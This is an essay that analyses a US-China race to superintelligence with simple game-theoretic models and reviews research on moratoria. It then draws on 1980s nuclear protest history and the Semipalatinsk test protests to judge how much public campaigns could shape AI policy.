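An agreement also has to hold when each side is tempted to break it. Suppose governments A and B must each decide at the same time whether to stop developing more powerful AI or to race. Each gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both race. A government that races alone gets 4, and one that stops alone gets 0. These numbers represent how much the leaders like each outcome, not how good it is for humanity.

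A movement in A can then make racing politically damaging. In the table, A loses 2 points either whenever it races or only when it races while B has stopped.

| Outcome | A's payoff without pressure | If A pays whenever it races | If A pays only for racing while B stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B stops | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A stops, B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | -1 | 1 |

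Without pressure, A does better by racing whether B stops (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If A faces the political penalty whenever it races, stopping becomes its better choice whatever B does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B stops, and 0 instead of -1 if B races. B has no such movement at home, so it keeps racing. The campaign in A has fully succeeded in stopping A, but A's payoff has fallen from 1 to 0 and B's has risen from 1 to 4. Whether the world is safer depends on how dangerous B's programme is on its own, which the payoffs do not measure.

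Now suppose voters in A punish racing only if B has stopped. A then does best by matching B, because stopping gives it a payoff of 3 rather than 2 if B stops, and racing gives it 1 rather than 0 if B races. B still does better by racing whatever A does, so both race, as they did before the movement existed.

The outcome can change if both governments face this conditional penalty. If both have stopped, a government that resumes gets 2 instead of 3, so neither wants to resume. If both are racing, a government that stops gets 0 instead of 1, so neither wants to stop. Joint stopping and joint racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects the other to do. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will stay at their posts.

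Let *p* be the probability that the other side stops. Stopping earns 3 if the other side stops and nothing if it doesn't, so it is worth 3*p* on average. Racing earns 2 if the other side stops and 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth 2*p* + (1 - *p*), or 1 + *p*. Stopping is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half.

A stronger movement would lower the trust that each government needs. If the political penalty for racing is *c* instead of 2, stopping is worthwhile when the probability that the other government will stop is above 1/*c*. A penalty of 4 would lower that threshold to a quarter, but a penalty of 1 or less would never be enough. If voters in both countries imposed a penalty above 1 whether or not the other country stopped, both governments would stop without needing to trust each other. That would take a powerful movement in each country, and each would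 have to persuade its voters to accept the risk of stopping alone.

### Where the race game is too simple

Real governments choose more than once, and not always at the same time. If B had to choose first, knowing that A would match its choice, B would get 3 for stopping and 1 for racing, so it would stop. Conditional pressure in A alone would then be enough to make both stop. But A would have to see what B was doing and restart quickly if B broke its word, and B would have to believe that voters in A would punish their government for continuing to race if B stopped.

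If voters want to punish their leader for racing only when the other country has stopped, they need to know whether it has. A leader who wants to race can accuse the rival of cheating, and without trusted inspectors the public can't easily tell whether the accusation is true. Verification therefore matters to campaigners as well as to governments.

Repeated rounds also make a joint stop easier to sustain. A government that breaks the stop gains 1 point immediately, but it loses 2 points in every later round if the other side then races permanently. Even without any political penalty, joint stopping can hold if each government values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. With superintelligence, however, there may not be a next round, and a country that expects a decisive lead has less reason to fear retaliation.

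The two sides are rarely equal. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and falling behind pushes them towards the unsafe choice. In any single round, both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. The dilemma comes from the risk of disaster, which builds up over time, so a leader who looks only at the next few months might never notice it. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so the unsafe pair does worse once the risk exceeds about 13%.

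Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American decision to race could provoke China into racing too.

### How belief in catastrophe changes the payoffs

Fear of a shared catastrophe can have the same effect as pressure from voters. If we use the original payoffs, without voters, but both leaders believe that the danger lowers each side's payoff by 2 when either side races, then racing alone brings 2 and stopping alone brings -2. Each side gets -1 if both race and 3 if both stop. A leader who expects the other to stop will stop (3 against 2), and one who expects the other to race will race (-1 against -2). This is the stag hunt again, with the same threshold of one half. If only A's leader believes in the danger, B will race whatever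 A does, so A will race too.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before a country that could build superintelligence alone would rather hold back. If nobody builds it, each side gets 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets *W* and the other loses something. If the builder loses control, both sides lose *D*. The probability of catastrophe must then exceed *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 50% if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times worse, and 1% if it is 99 times worse.

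The post points out that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Fear of China therefore can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how much a country must trust its rival before stopping. Suppose that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a probability of 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, stopping is the better choice when the chance that the rival also stops is above 44%. If losing is three times as bad, that chance has to be above 62%. Campaigns that make the rival sound monstrous can therefore make a pause harder to reach, even if they also convince people that the technology is dangerous.

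Others doubt that leaders value things this way. A commenter on the post noted that superintelligence might let the people in charge live far longer, so winning could be worth a great deal to them personally. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that states care more about their capability relative to a rival's than about safety. In its account, each country cuts safety work to the minimum because defeat by a rival seems more immediate than loss of control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that states put survival first. The reasons for wanting superintelligence before anyone else are then also reasons to fear the race, and the problem is one of trust.

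So the disagreement is mostly about what leaders fear more, and movements can influence that. The threat of losing votes works even on a leader who doesn't believe AI will cause a catastrophe. But it lasts only as long as voters care, whereas a leader who fears the catastrophe has a reason to stop even if the public loses interest.

### The moratorium model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a country's self-interest. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the winner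 loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*, which can be larger than 1.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, each state has a 50% chance of winning if both pause, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82% but also takes on the 15% risk. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 - 0.15*C*), which is below 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking a joint pause above that value.

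Pausing while the rival races is harder to justify, because the pausing state keeps only an 18% chance of winning and lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. Under the formulas, this is worthwhile when *C* is above about 8.9. So when *C* is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in what Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world, where both would rather pause together but each will race if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

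These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, a joint pause becomes stable at a *C* of about 0.8. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, *C* has to reach about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

When one state is ahead, the state behind is the main obstacle to a joint pause. If the leader would win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader will keep to a joint pause once *C* reaches about 0.4, but the state behind will do so only once *C* reaches about 2.8. If the leader would win 95% of the time, it can pause even while the other races, and the other will race until *C* reaches about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this the Subversion world. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly predicts that the incentives to sign an agreement will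 be sensitive to the gap between the two leading states.

This seems to contradict Trump's view that slowing down would be a favour to China, because in the model the leader keeps its advantage during a joint pause. The model does not cover a ceiling on capability, under which China could catch up and Trump's objection would be stronger.

"Pause" also has an unusual meaning in the model. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk of losing control. Pausing therefore means taking as much care as needed, and the model assumes that enough care makes the technology safe. It includes no payoff for a long prohibition under which nobody builds superintelligence, the outcome many campaigners want. A leader who expected great benefits from the technology might accept the model's pause but refuse the prohibition.

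Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite the 2023 open letters, opinion polls, the international AI safety summits and President Biden's executive order, which Trump has since rescinded. These are good evidence that concern spread between 2023 and 2024, but weaker evidence about *C*, since a government can fund a safety institute while still fearing defeat more than catastrophe. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. This is a reason to check their reading of recent events more carefully, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

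In the model, each country is a single actor and both face the same *C*. Roussel and colleagues list elections and differing beliefs among the things they left out. A pause could therefore be in both countries' interest and still fail because a third of the Senate objects, or because one leader fears catastrophe and the other doesn't. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a related conclusion with a simpler game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They expect countries to keep accelerating until common knowledge of the risks allows them to coordinate. Common knowledge means that each government knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. An American movement can help convince the Chinese government that Americans are afraid, but it can't show Americans what China's leaders believe.

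## The nuclear freeze and the 1987 missile treaty

In the early 1980s, while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear missiles, millions of people in the United States and Western Europe protested against the weapons. American campaigners wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, while European campaigners mainly wanted to keep new American missiles out. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Historians and former campaigners still disagree about how much the protests influenced the agreement, but several of the officials involved have explained their decisions.

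### A freeze by both superpowers

Randall Forsberg, who devised the freeze, entered arms control as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a nuclear test ban had broken down because the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. She wondered why the two countries had not settled on five, Bradford Martin writes in *Calling to Halt* (2011), a history of the campaign.

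In 1980 Forsberg wrote *A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the two superpowers for a mutual and verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She pointed out that they already had about 50,000 nuclear weapons between them and planned to build 20,000 more. Other peace groups had called for a moratorium, but Forsberg reworked the idea to appeal to mainstream America by presenting it as a manageable first step towards disarmament. William Colby, a former CIA director, endorsed the freeze, and so did George Kennan, who had shaped American policy at the start of the Cold War.

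In a New York Times/CBS poll, 72% of Americans supported a freeze, but about as many opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union was already ahead. With AI, the Chinese government is more likely than the American one to object that a freeze would leave its rival ahead.

Activists met in Washington in March 1981 to plan a national campaign. Some saw the freeze as a goal in itself, while others, including Forsberg, saw it as a winnable first battle in a wider fight against militarism. They agreed to campaign on the freeze alone and to build support slowly from the bottom up, and Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class".

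By then the idea was spreading through local votes. Voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts had backed a similar proposal by three to two in November 1980. Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire followed in March 1981, and a year later 159 of Vermont's 180 towns passed freeze resolutions.

On 12 June 1982 about 750,000 people marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York, in what was then the largest protest in American history. That November nine states voted on the freeze and eight approved it. Some 18 million Americans across the country voted on the question, and 60% of them were in favour.

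The closest of these victories was in California, where the measure won by 52% to 48%. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who financed the campaign there, had pressed for the text to assure voters that the United States would verify Soviet compliance. He also wanted to drop a call to spend the savings on social needs, which polls suggested could cost the measure nearly 10% of voters. If the polls were right, the measure would have lost had that call stayed in.

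The movement's later success in Congress mattered less. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, then passed one in May 1983 after the elections added 26 votes for it. By then, members had heavily qualified the resolution. It was not binding and applied only to weapons that both sides agreed they could verify. Either country could also abandon the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. A few weeks later, both chambers approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile that could carry several warheads. Kemper notes in *More Than a FREEZE* that the Republican-controlled Senate never passed a freeze.

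Members of Congress could vote for both the freeze and the MX missile in the same season because few of their voters would punish them for it. The campaign's leaders described its support as "a mile wide and an inch deep". AI campaigners face the same problem of shallow support, even though polls show large majorities for slowing down AI.

President Reagan at first blamed the freeze on "foreign agents" who manipulated sincere Americans. In a televised speech in March 1983, he granted that its supporters wanted peace but argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet build-up. In the same speech he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles before they reached American soil. Critics called it Star Wars. Nobody knew how to build it, but it let Reagan offer people hope of safety from nuclear war without an agreement with Moscow. In 1984 he won 49 of the 50 states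 against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, and the movement declined quickly.

Martin thinks the campaign was too polite. It had no radical wing that might have made national leaders want to deal with the moderates. The European movement had such a wing but still failed to stop the missiles it opposed.

### Missiles for Europe

In December 1979 NATO decided to place hundreds of American cruise and Pershing II missiles in five European countries. It also offered talks on intermediate-range missiles to the Soviet Union, which was deploying its own, the SS-20. Because of this offer, European politicians who needed to calm their voters could ask Washington to negotiate.

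Reagan's election alarmed many Europeans, and his talk of a nuclear exchange that might stay limited to the battlefield alarmed them more. In 1981 and 1982 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Bonn, London, Paris, Rome and Amsterdam. Membership of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew from 9,000 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985. Unlike the American Freeze, CND hoped that disarmament by the West alone would shame the Soviet Union into following, although it supported mutual steps when they seemed more promising.

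The protest at Greenham Common, a British air base due to receive 96 cruise missiles, began in September 1981 with a march by 36 women from Wales. Some of them stayed and set up a camp, from which they blockaded and trespassed on the base. In December 1982 about 30,000 women linked arms around its nine-mile fence. The protest lasted nineteen years.

Officials in Washington disagreed in early 1981 about whether to open the talks. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, did not want to give in to what he called European "blackmail". Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, wanted the missiles in Europe but thought the allies would not accept them unless talks began soon. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, visited Reagan in May and told him that talks were a political necessity. Reagan then promised to give the two halves of NATO's decision equal weight, according to Wittner's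 *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*.

On 18 November 1981, Reagan announced the American proposal, which became known as the zero option. Under it, the Soviet Union would scrap all its intermediate-range missiles in Europe and Asia, and the United States would not deploy the cruise and Pershing missiles. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who pushed for it, did not mind that Moscow would probably refuse. He recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was at first doubtful because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". Thomas Graham of the government's arms control agency later called the proposal a formula for stalemate, meant to ensure the deployments went ahead. Reagan's directive gave the negotiators no fallback position.

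The Soviet Union did refuse. The first American missiles arrived in Europe in November 1983, despite another round of huge demonstrations, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. In January 1984 Reagan gave a warmer speech about arms control. A year later the Soviet government agreed to new talks, and in March 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev signalled that he would accept a deal that left no intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Early the next year he stopped insisting that the deal depend on limits to Star Wars.

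Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed each side's inspectors to visit the other's missile sites. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

### Rival explanations of the treaty

The protests probably led the United States to negotiate earlier than planned. According to a former campaigner writing in The Nation, Weinberger told a meeting of Catholic bishops that serious negotiations would have to wait until the country had rearmed, which he thought would take eight years. But the talks on European missiles opened in November 1981, Reagan's first autumn in office. The Freeze had won only a handful of local votes by then, so it deserves little credit. The pressure came from Europe, much of it through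 allied governments. When Knopf interviewed 23 American officials for *Beyond two-level games* (1993), 17 brought up the missile talks or European pressure before he had asked about either. He argued that Putnam's two-level game needed a third level for allies.

There is a stronger case that the Freeze influenced the talks on long-range missiles, known as START. Reagan proposed them in May 1982, two months after the Vermont town meetings, and they opened in late June, less than three weeks after the Central Park march. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that the administration had meant to finish modernising its weapons before negotiating. In his view, the Freeze made it negotiate with the Soviet Union sooner and hurry to prepare its own proposals.

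The reason Reagan softened his tone in January 1984 is less clear. David Cortright, a scholar and longtime disarmament campaigner, stresses in a 2025 article for the Kroc Institute that the administration moderated its language before Gorbachev came to power. This rules out Gorbachev as the cause, but it does not show that the movement was responsible. By then the Freeze was past its peak, Reagan was facing an election, and he said the military build-up had put the country in a strong enough position to negotiate. There is one direct sign that he was thinking about public opinion. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue and things got "hotter and hotter", he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

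Many in Reagan's administration believed that American strength had produced the treaty. A blog post, *Book review- Domestic Society and International Cooperation by Jeffrey W. Knopf* (2010), also credits the American build-up with both the INF Treaty and START. The timing gives this explanation some support. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the American missiles arrived, but the missiles stayed, and Moscow agreed to return to talks while Gorbachev was not yet in power. The missiles could strike Soviet territory from West Germany, which gave Moscow a reason to give up the SS-20. Before they arrived, Soviet leaders could hope that Western protesters would stop the deployment without Soviet concessions. A senior State Department official told Knopf that this had been "the Soviet game".

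But the build-up does not explain why the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko had all rejected the proposal or left it unanswered, the last two after American missiles were in place or about to arrive. Gorbachev accepted much the same offer, even though his country had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. His coming to power best fits the timing of the breakthrough. He was also willing to make concessions without getting anything in return, such as the large cuts to Soviet conventional forces that he announced in 1988, so he might have given up some SS-20s even without the American deployment.

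Even if Gorbachev was decisive, the movement may have influenced the offer available to him. Wittner recounts that on the evening of Reagan's zero-option speech, the State Department official Richard Burt told Mary Kaldor, a British peace activist, that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". Burt was joking, at least in part. But Weinberger also traced the proposal to antinuclear groups, along with European politicians, and Reagan wrote that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe".

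Officials who wanted the zero option to fail could support it, and so could officials who wanted to calm the protests. Neither group seems to have planned for a Soviet leader who would accept it. Haig had told the National Security Council in 1981 that the United States would not want a zero option even if it could have one, and Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger later argued publicly against accepting it. By then Reagan had spent five years presenting it to Europeans as proof of his good faith. Refusing his own offer would have been embarrassing, and he also seems to have wanted fewer nuclear weapons.

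These explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Protest helped bring about both the talks and the proposal to eliminate the missiles, deployment gave the United States missiles to trade away, and Gorbachev accepted the offer. Kemper similarly finds little sense in crediting the treaty to either the peace movement or diplomacy alone. Wittner, however, attributes the arms control agreements of the nuclear age primarily to citizens' campaigns. That is hard to reconcile with the years from 1981 to 1985, when the largest protests produced talks but no agreement.

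The European protesters' failure to stop the American deployment in 1983 may have helped bring about the treaty, because Moscow would have had less reason to scrap its SS-20s if the American missiles had been kept out. But without the protests, Washington might have deployed the missiles without ever offering to remove them. Many members of the movement did not see the treaty as their achievement. The campaigner in The Nation remembers speaking at a conference of the German Greens soon after the breakthrough and finding delegates unsure what to make of it, because they had lost the fight over deployment.

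### Estimates of the protests' influence

A single treaty can't show whether protest usually has such an effect. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) studied what made the United States willing to enter strategic arms talks over the whole Cold War. Using multivariate analysis, which separates the influence of one factor from that of others, he found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek talks. He supported this with case studies, because many earlier accounts had treated the public either as an obstacle to agreement or as an audience for decisions leaders had already made.

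The case studies in Knopf's book on the subject take US willingness to cooperate as the thing to explain and antinuclear protest as the possible cause. They also consider the military balance, relations with the Soviet Union and the American economy, according to the 2010 review. Protest played different parts in them:

| President and talks | What moved the government | Part played by protest |
|---|---|---|
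| Eisenhower, test ban talks, 1958 | Officials used arguments that the protest movement had raised | Made testing the main subject of arms control |
| Nixon, talks on limiting strategic weapons, 1969 | Congress, and leaks that raised expectations of talks | Small, because no large antinuclear movement came first |
| Reagan, START, 1982 | Electoral pressure and a shift in Congress | A direct stimulus from the public |

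Nixon had already accepted the idea of talks and only wanted to delay them to gain leverage over the Soviet Union. The reviewer thinks even Knopf's modest claim for activism exaggerates its role in that case. Knopf's 1991 dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U. S. nuclear arms control policy*, an earlier version of the research, describes another way activism can influence policy, in which domestic activism interacts with the public diplomacy of a foreign government, especially the Soviet one.

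The statistical result is limited because the United States rarely decided to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War, so a few episodes can strongly affect the estimate. Fear of war may also have both brought people into the streets and pushed governments towards talks, and no analysis can fully separate the effect of protest from the effect of that fear. Governments also influence protest. *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020* (Heaney, 2024) compared party platforms with newspaper coverage of protests and found that the Democrats seemed to respond to protest, while protesters seemed to respond to the Republicans. For example, Reagan's talk of nuclear war drew many people to the Freeze before the Freeze influenced him.

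Another study, *Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007), found no success for the peace movement. It counted peace protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times from 1975 to 1995 and compared each year's total with the change in the defence budget a year later. Spending tended to rise rather than fall after years with many protests, though the relationship was weak. More protest was associated with more statements by politicians in favour of peace the following year, but not with a shift in public opinion on defence spending.

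Giugni had only about twenty yearly observations, and these comparisons did not adjust for other causes. Reagan's build-up probably caused both the protests and the higher spending. Giugni's and Knopf's findings can both be right, because Giugni's study measured budgets and Knopf's measured willingness to talk. A president could respond to public pressure by agreeing to talks while still funding the Pentagon's missiles. Alan Platt observed at the time that the administration was expanding its nuclear forces while cautiously pursuing arms control.

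In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison estimated that the protests raised the probability of Reagan's change of course by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the probability of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15 points. If we take the middle of each range and assume that the protests affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's course, his change of course made the treaties about 33 points more likely (10 divided by 30).

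Harrison made similar estimates for Sweden, which dropped its nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the nuclear arsenal it had inherited from the Soviet Union. He gave protest 1 to 15 points of the credit in Sweden and 5 to 15 points in Kazakhstan.

Harrison calls his ranges confidence intervals, but they are his own judgments after a few hours' reading on each case, and he warns that he may have missed important factors. He also discloses that he had taken part in AI protests. One of the events he assesses is unclear, because he describes it as Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze", and Reagan never accepted a freeze. The estimates are most useful as a ranking. Harrison thinks the protests influenced Reagan's actions much more than they influenced the treaties, which also needed Soviet consent, and the history supports this.

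### Talks, terms and the danger itself

Knopf distinguishes two ways protest can put arms control on a government's agenda. It can make a reluctant government act on the danger, as the Freeze did with Reagan. It can also make a government already open to talks take up a particular subject, as happened under Eisenhower. He had his own ideas, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology, and was not keen to halt nuclear tests. But protests in the United States and abroad over radioactive fallout led his administration to realise that talks would have to deal with testing first.

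The movement against AI risk now needs to influence what governments negotiate. The United States and China have already agreed to talk about AI, without any march close to the size of the nuclear freeze march in Central Park, but they have not agreed to talk about limits on its development. The test-ban protests suggest that public pressure can change the subject of a negotiation, provided that it reaches the government while the agenda is still open.

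Knopf found that movements had little influence over the details once serious bargaining had begun. The zero option fits this finding, because the administration chose it before the first session, and after that the protesters could neither make it more generous nor persuade Moscow to accept it. E. P. Thompson, a historian and a leader of the European movement, answered Reagan's offer with "yes, but MORE", but won no further concessions. In START, Reagan proposed reductions instead of a freeze, which let him sound more ambitious than the campaigners while he kept building new weapons.

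Movements may matter again after a treaty is signed, when they can help a president win Senate votes for it. The INF Treaty hardly needed such help, since the Senate approved it 93 to 5 in 1988. Reagan's reputation as a hawk made it hard for conservatives to claim he had been soft on Moscow.

The movement may also have reduced the danger in ways that didn't require an agreement. Cortright credits campaigners with helping to cut the planned MX force from 200 missiles to 50, and with persuading Congress in 1992 to stop funding nuclear tests. Neither decision depended on a treaty. The Reagan administration also began to talk less freely about fighting a nuclear war. If the milder language made Soviet leaders less likely to mistake an exercise or a false alarm for an attack, it lowered the risk immediately.

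In his 2018 paper, Knopf also suggested, more speculatively, that protest changes what leaders know and how they think. Leaders have to learn what a nuclear war would do and then decide what policy follows. Protest can help by drawing experts and journalists to the subject, and negotiations force officials to write briefings and leaders to read them. Knopf says there is some evidence that the Freeze drew out Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons.

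Learning the facts does not guarantee a safer policy, however, and its effect can be hard to predict. Knopf points out that some people conclude from the power of nuclear weapons that countries must abolish them, others that countries must make deterrence more stable, and others that their own country needs more of them than its enemy. Reagan, for example, shared the campaigners' wish to escape the threat of nuclear destruction, but he looked to a new technology, Star Wars, to do it. At Reykjavik he and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on far deeper cuts than the INF Treaty later required, but the talks broke down because Reagan would not confine Star Wars to the laboratory.

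The INF Treaty reduced the danger, especially in Europe, where the Pershing II could have reached its targets within minutes and left Soviet leaders almost no time to check a warning. But the treaty covered only a small part of the two arsenals, and each side could remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles and reuse the material. The START treaty of 1991 dealt with the long-range weapons, but by then the Freeze had long since faded and the Soviet Union was about to collapse. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew.

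## When only one side has a free public

Western protesters in the 1980s could threaten to vote their leaders out, but nobody could do that to Brezhnev. Campaigners against AI risk face a similar imbalance. They can march past OpenAI's offices and lobby Congress, but the Chinese government does not let independent groups campaign this way in Beijing. If public pressure reaches only one of the two main AI powers, it may weaken that country without making anyone safer.

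### The asymmetry objection

*Struggling with The Bomb* (Ford, 2025), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, sets out this objection in full. A disarmament movement tries to make leaders do something they would otherwise refuse, which works best on leaders who answer to voters. During the Cold War, generally only the Western alliance had such leaders. Protest therefore made it harder for democracies to keep the weapons that deterred an attack, while barely affecting the Soviet arsenal. Protesters could help the dictatorships even if they all sincerely wanted both sides to disarm.

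The AI version of the argument is that if the West pauses, China wins. Suppose American voters force a two-year halt to the training of more powerful models. Chinese companies could use the time to catch up and take the lead, and China's leaders would have no reason to offer anything in return for a halt that was already happening. AI may be an even harder case than nuclear weapons, because a country that froze its nuclear arsenal could still deter an attack, while a country that stops developing AI might have no protection against a rival's superintelligence.

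Campaigners usually reply that they want both countries to stop. Da Rui and Fournes, for example, agree that pausing unilaterally is "no long-term answer". But a movement can't choose which part of its demand a government grants. Congress can restrict American companies by passing a law, while a treaty also needs China's consent, so politicians who want quick results may settle for the law.

The objection is also weaker for AI because of how the technology itself could fail. Ford thinks Western nuclear weapons protected the democracies, so anything that weakened those arsenals added to the danger. But an American company that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, so slowing that company down removes some risk even if China carries on. Whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how large the American lead is and how careful each country's developers are. If the United States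 is ahead by a year or more, as Trump says, a pause of a few months would shorten the lead without letting China overtake it.

### Soviet attempts to use Western protest

The Soviet government tried to exploit the imbalance. At home it allowed only an official peace movement. In the early 1980s an official of the state-run Soviet Peace Committee said that "public opinion and official opinion are the same in our society". In 1980 the government banished the physicist Andrei Sakharov to the city of Gorky. He had criticised the arms race and the Soviet human rights record.

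Abroad, communist governments funded the World Peace Council, which claimed to include 125 national peace movements. It gave Brezhnev a medal in 1975 and later blamed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan on the West and China. Its loyalty was easy to spot, so Soviet and East German intelligence also worked in secret. They passed money to Western disarmament groups, planted a forged document in two British peace magazines and sponsored Generals for Peace, a group of former NATO generals who criticised American nuclear policy.

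Soviet diplomats chose their proposals to suit the circumstances. In the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union had just deployed new missiles, they began calling for a nuclear freeze at the United Nations. A freeze would have locked in the Soviet position before the United States could respond.

Ford's best example of a Soviet success is the neutron bomb, which was meant to kill Soviet tank crews with radiation while doing less blast damage to West Germany. The Soviet bloc campaigned against it, European opinion turned, and President Carter put off production in April 1978. A KGB officer who later defected estimated that the campaign cost $200 million, and a Hungarian communist official said Moscow considered it one of its most successful operations of this kind since the Second World War. But intelligence services have every reason to claim credit for a decision they wanted, and West Germans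 had their own reason to dislike a weapon meant for use on their soil. Reagan began producing the bomb in 1981 but kept it in storage. The same intelligence services also worked against the NATO missiles due in 1983, but NATO still deployed them.

Ford does not claim that Moscow ran the Western movement. Many groups criticised both superpowers, and the Soviet-backed organisations never managed to control them. AI campaigners have reason to stay just as independent, because suspicion alone can hurt them. According to da Rui and Fournes, parts of the AI industry already portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. A group that publishes its funding and criticises Chinese developers as readily as American ones is harder to dismiss this way.

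### A protest that stopped Soviet nuclear tests

Ford concludes that antinuclear protest inside the Soviet Union had essentially no effect on nuclear policy, and hardly could have. This fairly describes most of the Cold War, but not its last years.

In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from two underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Geiger counters in a military settlement detected it, according to the protesters' own chronology, *'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1990). On 26 February the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, a candidate for the new Soviet parliament, interrupted a televised reading of his poems to call a public meeting. Two days later 5,000 people came and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named in solidarity with protesters at the American test site in Nevada. More than a million people signed its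 petition, and about 50,000 attended a rally near the site on 6 August, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*.

Testing continued at first, and the chronology lists explosions in July and September and two in October. By the end of October, miners in Karaganda were threatening to strike over the tests, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had supported the movement's demands in parliament. In November Kazakhstan's legislature voted unanimously to ask Moscow to decide on closing the site. Three days later the Soviet prime minister announced that there would be no more tests that year. The government later admitted that it had cancelled 11 of 18 planned tests because of the movement.

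Early in 1990 the government offered to close Semipalatinsk by 1993, after 27 more tests, but the campaigners refused. They also joined people in the Arctic to oppose moving the tests there. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) dates the last explosion in Kazakhstan to 19 October 1989 and the last Soviet test, in the Arctic, to October 1990. Kazakhstan closed Semipalatinsk for good in August 1991.

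Kazakh protesters got results before American protesters did, even though the Americans had been free to organise all along. The United States carried out more than a dozen further nuclear tests after the Soviet Union had stopped, and Congress imposed a moratorium only in 1992.

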